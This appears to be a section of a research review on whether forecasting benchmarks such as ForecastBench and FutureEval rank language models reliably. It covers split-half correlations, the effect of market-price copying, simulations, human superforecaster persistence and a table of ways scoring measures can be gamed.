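For *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research split the market questions in each of 25 ForecastBench rounds into random halves, ranked the models on each half and correlated the two rankings. The table shows the average correlations. The weight beside the price is the coefficient c from the equation for incremental information, which measures how much the forecast contributes to a fitted combination that also includes the price.

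| Measure | All 25 rounds | July 2024 round alone |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Weight beside the price | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Incremental information | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Only the Brier score ranks individual models reliably. The others would need far more data. If a test becomes k times as long, its reliability rises from r to roughly

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

By that formula, the weight would need about 24 times as many questions to reach 0.87, and incremental information about 68 times as many.

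Entries can rank similarly on two halves of a question set even when none of them has forecasting skill. Suppose half the entries copy the market price with a little noise and the other half guess. Every copier beats every guesser on both halves of the questions, while the order within each group is random. The expected correlation between the two rankings is then 0.75.

Something like this happened in the July 2024 round, where nearly all the leading entries had the price in their prompts. A model's Brier score was almost unrelated to its incremental information, with a correlation of 0.01. When Vaticinus pooled each model's results over all 25 rounds, the two models with the best Brier scores, Grok-beta and o3, had incremental information of 0.004 and −0.001 nats. Llama 3.1 405B had the most, at 0.013 nats.

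Two halves of one round also share the same news. In the hidden-coin contest, a gambler who guessed the coin correctly would usually lead on both halves, and the ranking would look reliable until someone tossed a new coin. A better test compares rankings from different periods. Dominus reports a stability analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the correlation between rankings on market questions levelled off at about 0.8 to 0.9 after 50 days. About 70% of the models in the top quarter stayed there, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This stability is enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to choose among the leaders. A habit of copying also lasts longer than 50 days, so the analysis doesn't show how much of the stable order is due to skill.

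Model rankings can also depend on how the evaluator asks the questions. In ForecastBench-Sim, the test on simulated worlds, Lee and colleagues found that 24 models kept nearly the same order from one half of the worlds to the other, with an average correlation of 0.94. But when they asked FreeCiv questions one at a time instead of in batches, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at only 0.68 to 0.85, and some models moved by as many as 14 places. The two runs were also eleven days apart. When asked Micropolis questions one at a time, GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 65% to a quarter of them. The prompt had used 0.65 as an example of the answer format. With two questions per prompt, the model gave that answer only 2% of the time.

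### Recovering known skill in a simulation

Nobody knows a real forecaster's true skill, so a high correlation between two rankings could mean that both contain the same mistake. A simulation avoids this problem:

1. Create forecasters whose errors have a known typical size.
2. Create questions with known probabilities, and draw the outcomes at random.
3. Give each forecaster some of the questions.
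4. Rank the forecasters by the measure under test, and compare that order with their true order.

According to Dominus, in the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations the difficulty-adjusted Brier score correlated with true skill at 0.91, the Peer score at 0.81, a version of the Brier skill score at 0.78 and the plain Brier score at 0.64.

The plain Brier score does badly here but well in the split-half test because the two tests use it for different comparisons. Every model that Vaticinus ranked in a round had answered the same questions, while the institute wanted to compare forecasters who had answered different ones.

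The institute designed both the winning measure and the simulation, and a simulation favours whichever measure shares its assumptions. If the skill gaps between simulated forecasters are the same on every question, the two-way fixed effects model describes them exactly. Some of the institute's scenarios made the test harder by choosing questions that the market and the forecasters found difficult to different degrees. But real forecasters trail the market by less on hard questions than on easy ones, as the pass-through of 0.674 indicates. If the simulated forecasters did the same, the winning measure's lead of 0.91 over 0.81 might shrink. Unless some of them copy market prices or bet on shared events, the simulation also can't show whether a measure rewards those habits.

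Even a good measure needs many questions. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses simulation to estimate how many it takes to identify the better of two forecasters. Suppose 100 events each have a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time, and another says 40% or 60% at random. The perfect forecaster fails to come out ahead about 18% of the time. The test would need about 800 questions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant lead.

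### Whether skill lasts from year to year

An AI system seldom stays the same for a year, so the best evidence on lasting skill comes from people. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes the setting in which the Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters. Several research groups ran separate tournaments on the same questions, which covered several subjects and had time horizons from a few weeks to several months.

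AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, with some regression to the mean. If reaching the top 2% were only luck, about 2% of them would have repeated it. Differences between forecasters were also large. In the second year, the best superforecaster scored 0.14, compared with 0.53 for giving every option equal odds.

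The project's own researchers made the stronger claim, in the abstract of *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, that superforecasters defied regression to the mean two years in a row. Both accounts could be true, because individuals can lose their place while the group stays accurate. The project also put its top performers into elite teams each year. Teamwork improves accuracy, so it could have hidden some of the decline expected as good luck ran out. To measure how well individual skill lasts, the project would have had to leave some top performers working alone.

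A much smaller study seems to contradict this, but its sample is too small to settle the question. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* reports on two contests on COVID-19 for public health practitioners in England, with 17 people in the first and nine of them in the second. The nine people's results in the two contests were barely correlated. If the true correlation were 0.65, a sample that small could easily give anything from about 0 to 0.9.

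The Good Judgment results are good evidence that a Brier score measures something lasting when people answer many of the same questions over many months. They are weaker evidence that it does so in a contest of 50 questions, or on a leaderboard where entrants answered different sets of questions.

### Whether one benchmark predicts another

If several benchmarks measure the same skill, they should rank the same models similarly. Lee and colleagues compared three live benchmarks against their own simulated worlds and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of general ability into one scale.

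| | FutureEval | Prophet Arena | Simulated worlds | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| FutureEval | – | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Prophet Arena | – | – | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Simulated worlds | – | – | – | 0.86 |

The correlations with Prophet Arena are the least certain because it covers only nine of the 24 models. With nine models, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9.

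ForecastBench agrees least with the other measures, and the choice of models doesn't fully explain this. On the 14 models that both ForecastBench and FutureEval covered, scores in the simulated worlds had a correlation of 0.46 with ForecastBench scores and 0.85 with FutureEval scores. The interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 0.79. The correlation with ForecastBench was lower possibly because its scores were close together, from 54.6 to 61.1, so a little luck could reorder them. Help from market prices could also have contributed, but nobody has tested either explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute runs both ForecastBench and the simulated version, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the disagreement.

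General capability could also explain the high correlations. The models range from Llama 4 Scout to Claude Fable, and Fable would outscore Scout on almost any demanding test. When Lee and colleagues removed the part of each ranking that general capability could predict, the simulated worlds' correlations fell to 0.59 with FutureEval, 0.67 with Prophet Arena and −0.25 with ForecastBench. All three intervals included zero. Forecasting may need little besides general ability, but these data can't show that the benchmarks measure anything more.

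Results from specialised systems are more useful at the top of the rankings, where general capability differs less. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that its system ranked first of 163 bots partway through the summer 2026 FutureEval tournament and ahead of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench. The company developed the system mostly on resolved questions, so at least some of what it learned carried over to live ones. Cassi also did well on ForecastBench, in FutureEval and in the Metaculus Cup. Developers naturally publicise systems that do well everywhere, but luck in one contest wouldn't produce such consistent results.

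### Conditional, rare and long-range questions

Good results on ordinary questions are weaker evidence of skill on other kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute had already found AI systems worse at conditional questions, and Alexander adds that the systems seemed partly to misunderstand what such questions meant. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump.

Lee and colleagues found a more specific weakness in FreeCiv forecasts, which is that models misjudge how far to revise a probability when they learn something new. Models forecast an event, learned one true fact about what happened later in the game, and forecast the event again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five points, they moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But because of these errors in size, their forecasts were no more accurate on average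 after learning the fact, and only seven of the 24 models improved. As a control, the researchers asked some questions again without revealing anything, and the forecasts moved by about 3 points on average, compared with 19 points after a real fact. The models were therefore responding to the information and not just answering inconsistently.

In Micropolis, the average true chance of the rare events was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. In FreeCiv, the nine models that beat the base rate on rare events were the ones that gave low probabilities to everything, which lowered their scores on more likely events. A benchmark made up only of rare events would therefore reward models for giving low probabilities regardless of the question.

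Numeric questions can also change how models rank. In an earlier version of ForecastBench-Sim, Lee and colleagues found that some models ranked high on yes-or-no questions but lower on numeric ones.

The simulated evidence is more encouraging for long horizons. In Micropolis, more capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions at every horizon from three to ten game years, with correlations between capability and performance of 0.71 to 0.82. Evidence from real events will take longer, because ForecastBench collected its first forecasts in July 2024 and none of its three-year forecasts has come due.

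### Applying the exploits on purpose

An evaluator can also test a measure by entering forecasters that use a known trick and checking whether their scores improve. ForecastBench ran models with and without the market price in the prompt, which tests the effect of copying that price. Across the 17 model families that Vaticinus compared in the July 2024 round, including the price improved the Brier score by a median of 0.033, while incremental information rose only from 0.0008 to 0.0028 nats.

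The weight given to a model's forecast when fitted alongside the price fell by a median of 0.19, although the models had hardly any information of their own to lose. When the forecast and the price are nearly equal, the fitting procedure can move weight from one to the other with little effect on the fit, so a low weight is poor evidence of copying.

Incremental information passes the copying test but is seriously vulnerable to gambling. Suppose an election is a toss-up and the market gives every related policy a 50% chance. Half the policies have an 80% chance if the first candidate wins and 20% otherwise, and the other half are the reverse. A gambler assumes the first candidate will win and forecasts 80% or 20% for each policy accordingly. These forecasts add 0.19 nats per question whoever wins, about twice the individual superforecasters' figure. If the first candidate loses, the fitted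 weight turns negative and reverses every forecast, so a forecaster who was wrong about most of the policies could rank first. Taking the weights from earlier rounds would reveal the problem. Testing on other questions from the same round, as Vaticinus did in one check, wouldn't, because those questions depend on the same election.

Some corrections for question choice create a new way to game the score. People on Good Judgment Open can choose easy questions, so *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracted each question's average Brier score from the individual scores and divided the result by their standard deviation. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) standardised scores similarly for each question and day, and filled in equal probabilities wherever a forecasting system had given no answer.

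*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that ForecastBench's adjustment keeps the score proper because it subtracts an amount that the forecaster can't influence. Dividing by the standard deviation of the field's scores makes a score improper, because that standard deviation depends on the outcome. Suppose an event has a true chance of 5%, and half of a large field says 2% while the other half says 8%. The standard deviation of the Brier scores is 0.003 if the event doesn't happen and 0.057 if it does. An error counts 19 times as much when the event doesn't happen, so the forecast with the best expected score is 0.3% instead of 5%. This does little harm in a study of old forecasts, because the forecasters didn't know about the formula, but a public leaderboard that used it would reward anyone who worked out how to exploit it.

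The table below assumes that the evaluator leaves unanswered questions out of the score, scores whichever questions have resolved and takes no precautions against gaming. Skipping means that the entrant chooses which questions to answer. Question choice means that the evaluator chooses which questions to ask, or that a developer chooses which results to publish. Gambling means making many forecasts that depend on one shared event or, when the measure is profit, betting on a few long shots. None of the measures fully solves early scoring, because no formula can supply the outcomes of unresolved questions.

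| Measure | Skipping | Copying the price | Question choice | Early scoring | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Improves if only near-certainties remain | Matches the market | Improves if almost everything resolves no | Favours yes on "by December" questions | Costs nothing on average on toss-ups |
| Calibration | Improves if only questions with a known base rate remain | Matches the market | Improves on sets with a known base rate | Makes honest forecasts look too low | Can look perfect if the bet wins |
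| Mean Brier score | Improves if only near-certainties remain | Beats most entries | Improves with more near-certainties | Favours high forecasts on "by" questions | Worsens the average but can win first place |
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | Weak entrants gain by answering only toss-ups | Beats most entries | Mostly corrected, but leads vary with difficulty | Favours high forecasts, since the market is also scored early | Can still win first place |
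| Peer score | Average improves on questions others get wrong; totals limit this | Beats a field less accurate than the price | Difficulty mostly cancels, but specialists gain | High forecasts beat the field | A winning bet beats the field on every linked question |
| Edge over the price | Improves where the price looks wrong | Zero, or positive if the comparison price is older | Improves on thinly traded markets | High forecasts beat the price | A winning bet beats the price on every linked question |
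| Incremental information | Improves where the price looks wrong | Zero, unless the comparison price is older | Thin trading leaves more to add | The fit removes a uniform lean to yes, but not one limited to "by" questions | Improves whether the bet wins or loses |
| Profit | Choosing bets is fair; choosing which to report is not | Nothing at live prices, a gain at stale ones | Thin markets show profits few could collect | Early wins count while losing contracts stay open | A few lucky long shots can outweigh many losses |
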